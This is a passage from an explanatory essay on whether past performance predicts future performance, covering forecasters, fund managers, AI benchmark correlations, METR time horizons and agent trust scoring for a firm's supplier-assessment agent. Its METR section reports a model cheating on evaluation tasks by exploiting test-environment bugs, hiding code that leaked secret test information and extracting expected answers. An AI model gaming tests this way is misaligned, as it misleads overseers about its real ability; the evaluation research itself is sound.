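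Showing a reduction in deaths could take fewer than 11 billion miles, because that number assumes a small improvement. If Waymo's cars truly reduced deaths by 80%, they would have about an 87% chance of showing a death rate below the 2013 one after 580 million miles, roughly twice their present total. But Waymo built most of its record by carrying passengers on public roads, after the decision that Kalra and Paddock had hoped to inform. A manufacturer that waited for a similar record on factory-stopping mistakes would first have to rely on the agent in tens of thousands of cases where such a mistake was possible.

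## Whether past performance predicts future performance in people

With enough scored tasks, a firm can measure how well someone has done so far. To predict how well they will do next year, the firm must also assume that whatever produced those results will continue. Researchers have tested this assumption on several kinds of experts, and it holds up well for people who forecast world events a few months ahead but badly for people who manage investment funds.

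### Why the top scorer usually falls back

A person's performance score for a year reflects both skill and luck. The person with the best score is probably skilled, but she was probably lucky too, since someone equally skilled with worse luck would have scored lower. Her skill should last into the next year, but her luck will on average be ordinary, so we should expect her to do worse, though still better than most people. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s, when he noticed that the children of very tall parents tend to be tall, but less so than their parents.

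The best estimate of a person's true level is the weighted average used earlier for pooling task families, rearranged to show how far the score falls back:

best estimate = group mean + reliability × (person's score − group mean)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that isn't due to chance. If people's skill stays the same and their luck in one year is unrelated to their luck in the next, reliability equals the correlation between their scores in the two years.

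Suppose the average Brier score in a forecasting tournament is 0.30, the winner scores 0.14, and the reliability is 0.65. (These figures are close to those of a real tournament described below.) The winner's expected score next year is 0.30 + 0.65 × (0.14 − 0.30), or about 0.20. She will probably lose about a third of her lead over the average even if she works just as hard.

The same formula predicts that the worst scorers will improve. A firm that sends its worst buyer on a training course will usually see better results afterwards, even if he learned nothing from it.

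The winner's expected score also depends on which group she is compared with. If she belongs to a team of specialists who average 0.20, her expected score is nearer 0.16. It might be slightly worse, because reliability is lower in a group whose members are more alike.

### Forecasters of world events

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a series of small forecasting tournaments between 1984 and 2003 and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In the tournaments, 284 experts made about 28,000 predictions about politics and economics. The predictions were often only slightly more accurate than chance and usually less accurate than simple extrapolation from past trends. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later summarized the project in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), adding that experts struggled to beat people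 from other fields even on their own subjects. They also complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did.

Some people may be consistently good at forecasting even if the average is poor. A better test came from a tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. Five university teams competed, and the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, beat the others two years in a row. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 of its forecasters who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. IARPA chose the tournament's 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that suited their forecasters.

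The average Brier score was 0.30, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Giving every possible answer the same probability would have scored 0.53. The forecasters could choose which questions to answer, so Mellers and colleagues compared each person's score on a question with other people's scores on the same question. These relative scores had an internal consistency of 0.88, where 0 would mean that how well a person did on some questions was unrelated to how well they did on others.

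The differences also showed up early. After the first 25 questions had closed, when forecasters had tried an average of only 15, the researchers picked out the 100 forecasters with the best scores and the 100 with the worst. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups' scores differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. An average of 15 answers was therefore enough to separate the two groups, though probably not to tell one good forecaster from another.

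AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the correlation between individuals' accuracy in one year and the next at about 0.65. This is a little lower than the internal consistency of their scores would suggest. If scores from two years of questions have a reliability of 0.88, scores from one year should have a reliability of about 0.79, and the correlation between years should be about the same if nothing changed. The two figures may come from different sets of forecasters, or some people's skill or effort could have changed.

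Some of the consistency came from people's working conditions. The project had randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. Working in a team had a correlation of 0.30 with accuracy, compared with 0.22 each for intelligence and political knowledge, and 0.17 for training. Forecasters whose conditions continued into the second year stayed in them, so a good team could help the same person in both years. That person's record might then overstate how well they would forecast without the team.

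After its first year, the Good Judgment Project put its top 2% of forecasters into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they showed no regression to the mean in either of the next two years. A group selected for its top scores should have lost some of its lead, so something must have made up for it. The paper describes superforecasters as "partly discovered and partly created", and its explanations include motivation and better surroundings as well as ability. It is hard to say how much the teams contributed, because the project moved all of the top 2% into them instead of a randomly chosen half. Individuals were less consistent than the group. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next.

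### Fund managers

Managers of active mutual funds choose shares in the hope of beating the market. Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, sorted American funds by their returns in one year and tracked their later returns. The winners tended to stay ahead for a while, but Carhart traced most of this to lower costs and to the shares the funds already held, because shares that have recently risen tend to keep rising for some months. After accounting for these factors, the clearest persistence was among the worst funds, which continued to do badly.

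Among thousands of mutual funds, some will have excellent records by luck alone. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Fama and French (2010) therefore simulated funds whose managers had no skill and compared the spread of their results with that of real funds. They concluded that few managers had enough skill to cover their funds' costs.

More recent figures look no better. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* finds that, of the American large-company funds that began in the top half of the rankings, only 4.5% stayed there over the five years to December 2025. If each year's ranking were a coin toss, 6.25% would have. A fund could also rank in the top half without beating the index. In the scorecard's online edition, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report that 79% of active large-company funds did worse than the index, so most of those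 in the top half did too.

S&P Dow Jones Indices takes the low persistence as evidence that beating the market is usually luck. The company earns fees from index funds, which compete with active managers, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its test is also hard to pass, since a manager with a 70% chance of reaching the top half each year would have only a 24% chance of doing so four times in a row. But if many managers were that good, far more than 4.5% of the funds would have passed.

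### Why the two groups differ

Fund managers get feedback from prices every trading day, while the average question in the forecasting tournament stayed open for 109 days. But a change in a share's price is a poor guide to whether buying it was wise, because so much else affects the price. The forecasters, by contrast, got a definite answer to a precise question, and the project recalculated their scores whenever a question closed.

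The forecasters also made more independent bets than fund managers do. They tried an average of 121 questions, on subjects as unrelated as Greece's credit rating and Taiwan's presidential election. A fund may own 100 shares, but if its manager favours small technology companies, most of those shares will rise and fall together. The fund's effective sample size for a year could then be closer to five than to 100.

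Competition makes a fund manager's skill harder to see. A forecaster's Brier score for an election doesn't depend on how many others gave the same probability. But a fund manager profits from a good company only if other investors have underestimated it, and thousands of them are looking for the same bargains. Investors also move their money into successful funds, so the manager has to find more good shares or buy so many of her favourites that she pushes up their prices.

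Differences in skill between professional fund managers may be small compared with the effect of luck on a year's returns. Suppose their skill differs by a standard deviation of one percentage point of return a year, and luck adds a standard deviation of five points. The reliability of one year's result is then 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04. A manager who beat the average by eight points should expect to beat it by about 0.3 points the next year. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take 100 years of returns, so even a skilled manager's record can't show her skill during her career.

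Predicting late deliveries is probably more like the forecasting tournament than fund management, because one buyer can be right without another being wrong. But if all the firm's buyers have similar training and read the same credit reports, they may differ in skill as little as fund managers do, and last year's best record would mostly reflect luck.

### From months to decades

A manufacturer deciding where to build a factory may want to know which suppliers will still be reliable in ten years. Asking whoever has the best record on six-month forecasts would be convenient.

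There is some evidence that skill transfers between subjects. When Mellers and colleagues grouped the tournament questions by region, type of answer and length of time, people who did well on one group tended to do well on the others. A single underlying factor explained much of the variation. But the longest question was open for only 418 days.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence about forecasts of ten years or more and found very little he could use. Many old forecasts were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others were precise but hard to check. For example, a 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

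Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare their forecasts with. Many had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check the results. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of past forecasts, but it had several of the same problems. His review therefore couldn't establish whether long-range forecasting works, let alone whether people who are good at short-range questions are also good at long-range ones.

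He did find one hint in an unpublished report from the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance on a measure of discrimination. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before the close. The project had selected them mostly on shorter questions, so their skill seems to have carried over to forecasts made about a year ahead. But the 375-day result could only include questions that stayed open for more than a year, and there were probably few of them.

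Tetlock and colleagues could test much longer periods because Tetlock had asked some experts for 25-year forecasts in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people took part in the first round and 34 in the second. They gave the probability that each of 21 countries or groups would become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. These topics were chosen because they change slowly, which would give the forecasters a fair chance. The table shows average Brier scores, this time on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

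| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always giving the actual rate of change | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always giving the actual rate of change | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

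The baseline used rates that nobody could have known in advance, so beating it at 25 years is impressive. The nuclear specialists' advantage was mostly in discrimination, the ability to tell changes that would happen from those that wouldn't. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the others. Specialists on borders had no advantage. Error also grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons, so accuracy lasted longer on the subject where specialists led at the start.

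These results compare groups and subjects. The study doesn't report whether the individuals with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores, which is what someone using a track record needs to know. Even if it did, the same events could count toward both scores. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so anyone who gave it a high probability in 1997 scored better on the 5-year, 10-year and 25-year questions at once. Although the specialists made hundreds of forecasts, their lead depended heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only three countries on the nuclear list that changed status.

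Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The study also covered predictable subjects in a fairly calm period, so it couldn't test how long-range skill holds up on fast-changing subjects or in a more violent quarter-century.

A good record can depend on a single event. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 5% to the use of a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better. If one had happened in those ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 on the 10-year and 25-year questions, compared with 0.73 for the others. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and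 42%, so knowing which group had the better record would hardly change the estimate.

### Why short-range skill may not be enough

Long questions can require skills that short ones don't test. One is working out how a risk adds up over time. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its probability over T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A supplier with a 10% chance of missing a major delivery date in any six months has about a 65% chance of missing at least one in five years, if that risk stays constant. A buyer whose six-month forecasts are perfectly calibrated could still put the five-year chance at only 25%. In Tetlock and colleagues' study, most people who gave a five-year probability of at least 10% similarly failed to raise their estimates enough for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the calculated values. The calculation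 can also be wrong, since a supplier's risk may change when it gets a new owner or loses its best customer.

To predict a buyer's long-range performance from her short-range record with the regression formula, the firm needs the correlation between the two kinds of score. If it is 0.65, a buyer who is two standard deviations better than average on short-range questions should be 1.3 standard deviations better on long-range ones. If it is 0.1, she should be only 0.2 better, and her short-range record gives the firm little reason to choose her over someone else. Neither Muehlhauser's review nor Tetlock and colleagues' study provides this correlation, and a figure from geopolitics might not apply to suppliers.

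A firm can start measuring whether short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy by asking each forecaster, human or AI, for six-month forecasts on one set of suppliers and for two-year and five-year forecasts on another. Using separate suppliers prevents one lucky guess from improving both the short-range and long-range records. The firm could make its first useful comparison after two years. Until then, a good six-month record is a reason to trust the same person's future six-month forecasts, but only weak evidence about her five-year ones.

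## Whether past performance predicts future performance in AI agents

A firm that hires a human buyer knows her record from a few earlier jobs, but a firm that rents an AI agent can look up the underlying model's scores on dozens of benchmarks before the agent has assessed any suppliers. Those scores are useful only if they predict how well the agent will assess suppliers. The firm also needs to know whether a good record on metal suppliers predicts how well the agent will assess chip makers, or how well the version released next month will perform.

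### Scores that rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how the same models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was nearly as high between benchmarks on different subjects, such as maths and coding, as between benchmarks on the same subject.

One number can summarise a model's benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. This sum accounts for about half of the variation and gives positive weight to every benchmark. A second, much weaker pattern separates models that are good at agent tasks but worse at vision and advanced maths from models with the opposite profile. The title refers to Anthropic's Claude models,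 which are at one end of this second pattern.

The post offers two explanations for the dominant pattern. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers work on each separately and the scores still rise together. For the manufacturer, a high maths score is good evidence about supplier recommendations in the deep world, but in the contingent world it is good evidence only if the developer also trained the model on something like purchasing. The post treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and didn't get models that were exceptional at maths as a by-product.

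Researchers also disagree on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* mentions studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement mostly to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little of what models might be asked to do.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest test of whether performance transfers to professional work. Zhu used a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, four of which are "economic" benchmarks, meant to stand in for paid professional work or for jobs that require many steps with tools. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Splitting the eleven into three factors raised this to 81%, though the improvement disappeared with some statistical methods.

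The 77% may overstate how well the average would help a firm choose a model. The 96 model configurations in this test include older and newer models, and newer models are better at nearly everything. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation. But a firm chooses between models on sale at the same time, which differ much less. Zhu's prediction error was about 0.47 standard deviations. If the models on the firm's shortlist varied half as much as the full set and the error stayed the same, the average would explain about 10% of the differences between them. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its correlations, some of which compare models released six years apart.

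The eleven benchmarks also included the other three economic benchmarks, so Zhu's test doesn't show how well academic scores alone would have done. All the scores came from the same leaderboard, and Zhu leaves open whether any of them predict performance on real professional tasks.

### Matching a model's abilities to a task's demands

An average score predicts the same chance of success for every task, so it can't tell the firm which assessments are likely to go wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, built a predictor that works on single tasks. It has four steps:

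1. Write a scoring guide for each of 18 demands that a task can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding what other people believe. Most run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.
2. Have a language model apply the guides to every question in a large collection. Zhou and colleagues used 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.
3. Run the model under test on the collection and record which questions it gets right.
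4. Train a simple statistical program to predict success from the demands, plus a measure of how hard it is to guess the answer.

Steps 2 and 3 also produce a profile of the model's abilities. The model's ability on each scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 in some field of knowledge and a question requires 4, the model will probably fail, and the firm can see why.

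Two of the 18 scales measure things that make a question harder without requiring any particular skill. One is how unusual the question is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one. The other is volume, because getting ten easy sums all right is harder than getting one right, although it takes no more mathematical ability.

The predictor's AUROC, the measure of discrimination used earlier, averaged 0.84 on new questions of a kind it had trained on, 0.81 on tasks missing from the training data, and 0.75 on benchmarks missing entirely. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor gave a success a higher probability than a failure about three times in four. Assigning every question the model's average score would give an AUROC of 0.5. Calibration held up better, with an average gap between predicted and observed success of about 4 percentage points on the missing benchmarks.

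The preprint tested 15 language models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. Most of the drop on missing benchmarks came from the reasoning models, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make those models fail. *Nature* later published the work. In *ADeLe*, an article about it, Microsoft claims roughly 88% accuracy for predictions about models such as GPT-4o. The preprint reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar kinds of question. If Microsoft's figure comes from this, it doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions were right, and it doesn't apply to unfamiliar work.

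Most of the questions also have a known answer and take one step. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tried something similar on coding agents, which work through many steps. They extended item response theory, which separates ability from difficulty, by estimating a new task's difficulty from its description, the surrounding code, the tests and a correct solution. For new tasks from a familiar benchmark, the AUROC was 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.72 when using each agent's average success rate. When the researchers held out an entire benchmark, their best method scored 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.74 on another. Knowing the true difficulties would have given 0.91 on both.

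Some of that accuracy depended on information that a firm wouldn't have. One version of the method scored 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified with only the problem description, and 0.85 when it could also see the code, the tests and the correct solution. Before an agent writes a supplier assessment, the firm has no correct version to give the method.

For office work, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses human judgment instead of the correct solution. Experts in a job say how important each ability is for a task, and the method weights the agent's profile accordingly. The result measures how well the agent's strengths fit the task, but not whether the agent reaches the level the task requires. A manager could therefore use it to choose which agent to try, but not to decide how much of the agent's work to check.

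### METR's time horizon

A much simpler predictor uses one feature of the task, which is how long it takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives agents over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then fits a curve relating the time a person needs to the agent's chance of success. If h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time and t is the length of a new task, the curve has the form

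probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h/t)))

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls h the agent's 50% time horizon. The formula is the item response model again, with the logarithm of h as ability and the logarithm of t as difficulty.

An agent succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so the tasks it can do reliably are shorter. If b is 0.6, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 2.3 hours and 95% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes.

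METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June and got very different results depending on how it counted cheating. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task didn't allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

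To see what these would mean for the manufacturer, suppose a skilled person needs eight hours to write a supplier assessment, b is 0.6 under every rule, and the curve applies to purchasing as well as software.

| How cheating counts | 50% horizon | Predicted success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 57% |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 87% |
| As success | over 270 hours | over 95% |

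The same attempts at the same tasks could therefore predict that the agent fails more than four times in ten or less than once in twenty. Even under the usual rule, METR's 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, or from about 40% to 80% predicted success on the eight-hour task. With cheating left out, the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data at all. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.)

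METR's usual rule is probably the right one for predicting useful work, since a firm can't use an answer that the agent copied from a hidden file. But if the new work offers no such loophole, the agent might do the task honestly and succeed, and the rule would then have underestimated the agent. The manufacturer would face a similar choice if it found a sound recommendation that cited a credit report the agent never opened. If it counted this as a success, the record would make the agent's methods look better than they are.

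Anyone compiling a track record also needs a rule for results that change from one attempt to the next. Sediqin and colleagues ran the same professional tasks five times with each of five agents. Depending on the agent, results varied among pass, partial pass and fail on between 18% and 46% of the tasks. One attempt per task isn't enough to distinguish a lucky pass from a dependable one.

### Easy for people, hard for models

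METR's curve is based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. This is roughly true on average, but there are many exceptions. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., *Nature*, 2024) tested several generations of models on addition, word puzzles, geography, science questions and rearranging information. Newer models solved more of the hard items but still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, as judged by people. They were also less likely than older models to avoid a question, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer that human reviewers missed.

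A few impressive results can lead people to expect too much of an agent on other tasks. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about one question after seeing how a person or a model had answered another. People's expectations followed predictable patterns, but the models' abilities often didn't match them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because good answers elsewhere had made people too confident. Similarly, a purchasing manager who watches an agent work through a complicated debt restructuring may stop checking whether it has added up the invoices correctly.

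These models are now old, and many of their particular mistakes have disappeared. In Zhou and colleagues' later collection of questions, success rates ranged from 10% for an early OpenAI model to 84% for o1. The failures also seem less strange when difficulty is measured by what a question demands from a model. A long list of invoices is easy for a person with a calculator, but it has a high volume, and each line raises the chance of at least one slip. Measuring these demands makes such failures easier to predict, but a manager who relies on his own sense of what is easy may still be misled.

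### From passing tests to satisfying experts

The supplier agent's most important work has no automatic test. If a vendor advertises the agent's success rate on tasks that do have one, the manufacturer needs to know how many of those successes an expert would also accept. Software is a good place to study this, because the same code can be run against automatic tests and reviewed by the project's maintainers.

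METR made this comparison in August 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. About 38% of the agent's solutions passed the tests, but none could be added to the project as it stood. Some lacked documentation or proper tests of their own, and others had untidy code. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes on average to fix a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would take.

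In March 2026, METR published a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, in which four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 solutions by AI agents. They also reviewed human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so some of their rejections reflect changing standards or differences of opinion. After allowing for this, METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that had passed the tests.

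The agents might have satisfied the maintainers if they had been able to revise their code in response to comments, as a human developer normally would, but they had only one attempt. They also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current agents may do better. But an agent writing supplier assessments may also get only one attempt, and a manager who takes a 90% test score to mean that an expert would accept 90% of the agent's work could be badly wrong.

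The gap is probably wider for research. In the studies described earlier, Kirgis and colleagues' agent handled the engineering but chose badly between ideas, and experts accepted far fewer of Kosmos's interpretations than of its data analyses. Together with METR's results, these cases suggest that an agent will generally do no better on work that depends on judgment than on work that can be checked, but they don't show how much worse it will do.

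The manufacturer can measure the gap between passing an automated check and giving good advice for its own tasks. Suppose a program checks whether the figures in an assessment match the supplier's accounts. The expert then reads 40 randomly chosen assessments that passed and accepts 24 of the recommendations, or 60%. This estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, but it is direct evidence of how often assessments that pass the check also give acceptable advice, which public benchmarks mostly don't measure. The manufacturer would have to repeat the measurement for a new agent, because a model trained to pass such programs could get more figures right without giving better advice.

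### AI forecasters

Forecasting gives the cleanest record of how AI performs on work that nobody can check when it is done. The answers don't exist yet when the forecasts are made, so a model can't have memorised them. The forecasts can later be scored against what happened, without an expert's opinion, and people and models can be compared on the same questions.

Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025 that superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, while the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. If the models kept improving at the same rate, they would catch up in late 2026, although the 95% interval for that date ran from December 2025 to January 2028. In August 2026, the superforecasters' score was still better than copying market prices would have earned.

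AI systems have also competed against people in forecasting tournaments. ManticAI, a British company, came eighth in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, which had 60 questions, and an AI forecaster won the Cup in 2026. A win against human entrants is strong evidence that AI systems can compete with good human forecasters, but weaker evidence that the winning system is the best, because the winner of any short tournament has probably been lucky as well as skilled.

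How reliably a track record separates two forecasters depends heavily on the number of questions. Suppose the gap between their Brier scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 60 questions, the standard error of their average gap is about 0.026, which is larger than the 0.02 that separated superforecasters from GPT-4.5. Over the 500 questions in one ForecastBench round, it is about 0.009. Forecasts about the same election or share index tend to be right or wrong together, so the real uncertainty is larger in both cases.

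These results make it plausible that an agent could forecast late deliveries well, and the manufacturer can confirm this from its own outcomes. They are much less informative about the agent's recommendations, because forecasting tournaments never test judgments such as whether a second supplier is worth the money.

### One score per agent or one per skill

Once an agent has a record of its own, the firm must decide how finely to divide it. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) compares two ways of choosing among several agents. One gives each agent a single score and sends all the work to the agent with the highest score. The other scores each agent on each skill and sends each task to the agent with the highest score for the skill it requires. The second method can take advantage of agents' different strengths, but its scores are noisier because each is based on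 fewer tasks.

The compromise is to let each skill borrow evidence from related ones, much as partial pooling does for task families. Xia and Wang's estimate of an agent's success rate at a skill is

estimate = (successes at the skill + β × successes at related skills) / (tasks at the skill + β × tasks at related skills)

where β lies between 0 and 1. With β = 0 there is no borrowing, and with β = 1 a related task counts as much as a direct one.

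Suppose the expert has accepted 95 of an agent's 100 recommendations about metal suppliers but only three of its four about chip makers. With no borrowing, its score for chip makers is 75%, based on only four recommendations. With β = 0.1, ten recommendations about metal suppliers count as much as one about chip makers, and the score is (3 + 9.5) / (4 + 10), or 89%. With β = 1, it is 94%. The right value of β depends on whether agents that are good at one skill are usually good at the other, which the firm can estimate if it has records for several agents.

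In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, borrowing scores from related skills helped most when agents differed a lot, performance on the related skills was correlated, and each agent had few scored tasks per skill. With one scored task per skill, choosing agents by the borrowed scores led to a success rate 0.107 lower than always picking the best agent, compared with 0.176 lower without borrowing. Borrowing between unrelated skills made the choices slightly worse than not borrowing, unless the method first estimated from the data how related the skills were.

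Xia and Wang then looked at 14 real agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, including ones for payments, music and phone contacts. Different agents were best at different apps. Using the best agent for each app gave an average score of 0.784, compared with 0.743 for using the best overall agent for everything. The agents ran on models from the time of GPT-4, so current agents may be more alike or more specialised.

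Even the small gain from choosing the best agent for each app may be partly luck. The comparison chooses and scores agents on the same tasks, so lucky results inflate the gain, especially when there are few tasks. The gain was 0.01 on a harder set with about 48 tasks per agent and app, 0.04 with 24 tasks, and between 0.06 and 0.09 in subsets with 9 to 12. Xia and Wang explain this pattern by how strongly skills correlate in each set, but chance would produce a similar one. A firm should choose its specialists on one set of tasks and measure the gain on another.

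Borrowing has a more serious weakness when an agent has no record at all for the new skill. The top and bottom of the formula then both contain only borrowed evidence, so β cancels out. An agent that has never assessed a chip maker is given the full 95% from its record with metal suppliers, however small β is. In Xia and Wang's experiment, a newcomer with a perfect record at note-taking and none with phone contacts won all the phone work, although it was incompetent at that work. One successful note-taking task was enough for this to happen. The score is the same whether the agent's owner planned this or simply started with easy jobs.

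Their remedy is to allow no borrowing until the agent has at least one scored task in the new skill. This excludes an agent with no record in that skill, but one task is a weak requirement. If the metal specialist's first recommendation of a chip maker is unsound, its score with β = 0.1 is still 9.5/11, or 86%. The manufacturer would be safer requiring perhaps ten direct verdicts before it uses borrowed evidence to reduce checking.

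*TrustFlow* (Seliuchenko, 2026) also gives agents a separate reputation for each topic, but bases it mainly on which agents choose to work with which others. In a test with 50 agents, this method was good at finding specialists. But an agent can be chosen often and still be wrong, and for supplier recommendations the other agents may be no better than the manager at judging the work.

### When the agent changes version

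A track record applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions and tools. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so new instructions could change an agent's record even if the model stays the same. Giving the supplier agent a new search tool could also improve or worsen its record.

If only part of the combination changes, some of the old evidence still applies. Ge and colleagues treat a coding agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the surrounding software that provides its instructions and tools. When the firm first pairs a familiar model with a familiar scaffold, it can add their known abilities. On SWE-bench Verified, this method predicted the success of new combinations with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a prediction based on each task's average success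 rate. But it can't estimate the ability of an entirely new model or scaffold, which is what a major release usually brings.

Even when the prediction is available, the firm's own test results soon make it unnecessary. Ge and colleagues found that starting from the predicted ability saved about ten randomly chosen tasks. After about 40 tasks, the starting point made little difference to the estimate. The purchasing expert grades 40 recommendations a month, so the prediction would save her about a week of grading.

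Delivery forecasts are harder, because their outcomes take six months. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the lead on its capabilities index had changed after a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the best available model would change three or four times while the firm waited for one batch of outcomes, and the firm might have switched agents before it knew how good April's agent was.

The firm could instead keep one version for a year and build up a proper record, if the vendor continues to offer it. That may be sensible for a task where the current agent is good enough and a hidden weakness would be expensive. But the firm would give up improvements, and a newer agent with a short record could easily be better than an older one with a long record.

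The firm can reuse much of what it paid for, because the old assessments, the documents the agent had at the time, the outcomes and the expert's grading question don't depend on the agent's version. If the firm saved the documents, it can run the new version on 400 old suppliers whose outcomes are already known and score the forecasts the same day.

Recommendations take more work because the expert's old verdicts apply only to the old text. She has to grade the new version's recommendations, which takes four hours each. She may also remember how the suppliers turned out, so a colleague who hasn't seen the outcomes would be a better grader, if the firm has one.

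The larger danger is that the new version already has the answers. If a model finished training after a supplier went bankrupt, its training data may include reports of the bankruptcy, and an agent with a search tool can look it up. Turning off the search tool and giving the agent only the saved documents prevents the lookup but doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

Comparing the dates of past forecasts with the end of a model's training data helps, but it can leave a firm waiting months for a usable test. Suppose a new model's training data end in January and the vendor releases it in June. The firm shouldn't test it on a six-month forecast from December about whether a supplier would miss a delivery. Even if the supplier missed it only in May, news from January might already have shown that the supplier was in trouble. The first forecasts without this problem are from February,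 and the six months they cover end in August. If the leading model changes every seven weeks or so, another may have overtaken this one by then.

Private outcomes are safer. A late delivery to one factory rarely makes the news, so it probably isn't in the model's training data, whereas a bankruptcy or a strike is likely to be. The firm can also check for leakage. If the new version beats the old one by 0.04 Brier points on suppliers from before January but by only 0.01 on suppliers since, much of its apparent advantage may come from memorized outcomes. There will be few recent suppliers at first, so this check becomes more useful over time.

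Until enough new results arrive, the firm can use the old version's record as related evidence in Xia and Wang's formula. If the expert accepted 380 of the old version's 400 graded recommendations and has accepted 34 of the new version's first 40, then with β = 0.1 the estimate for the new version is (34 + 38) / (40 + 40), or 90%. This is halfway between the old version's 95% and the new version's 85%. As with the metal specialist, a new version with no verdicts of its own would be given an estimate of 95%, whatever value of β the firm chose.

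## When the agent responds to being scored

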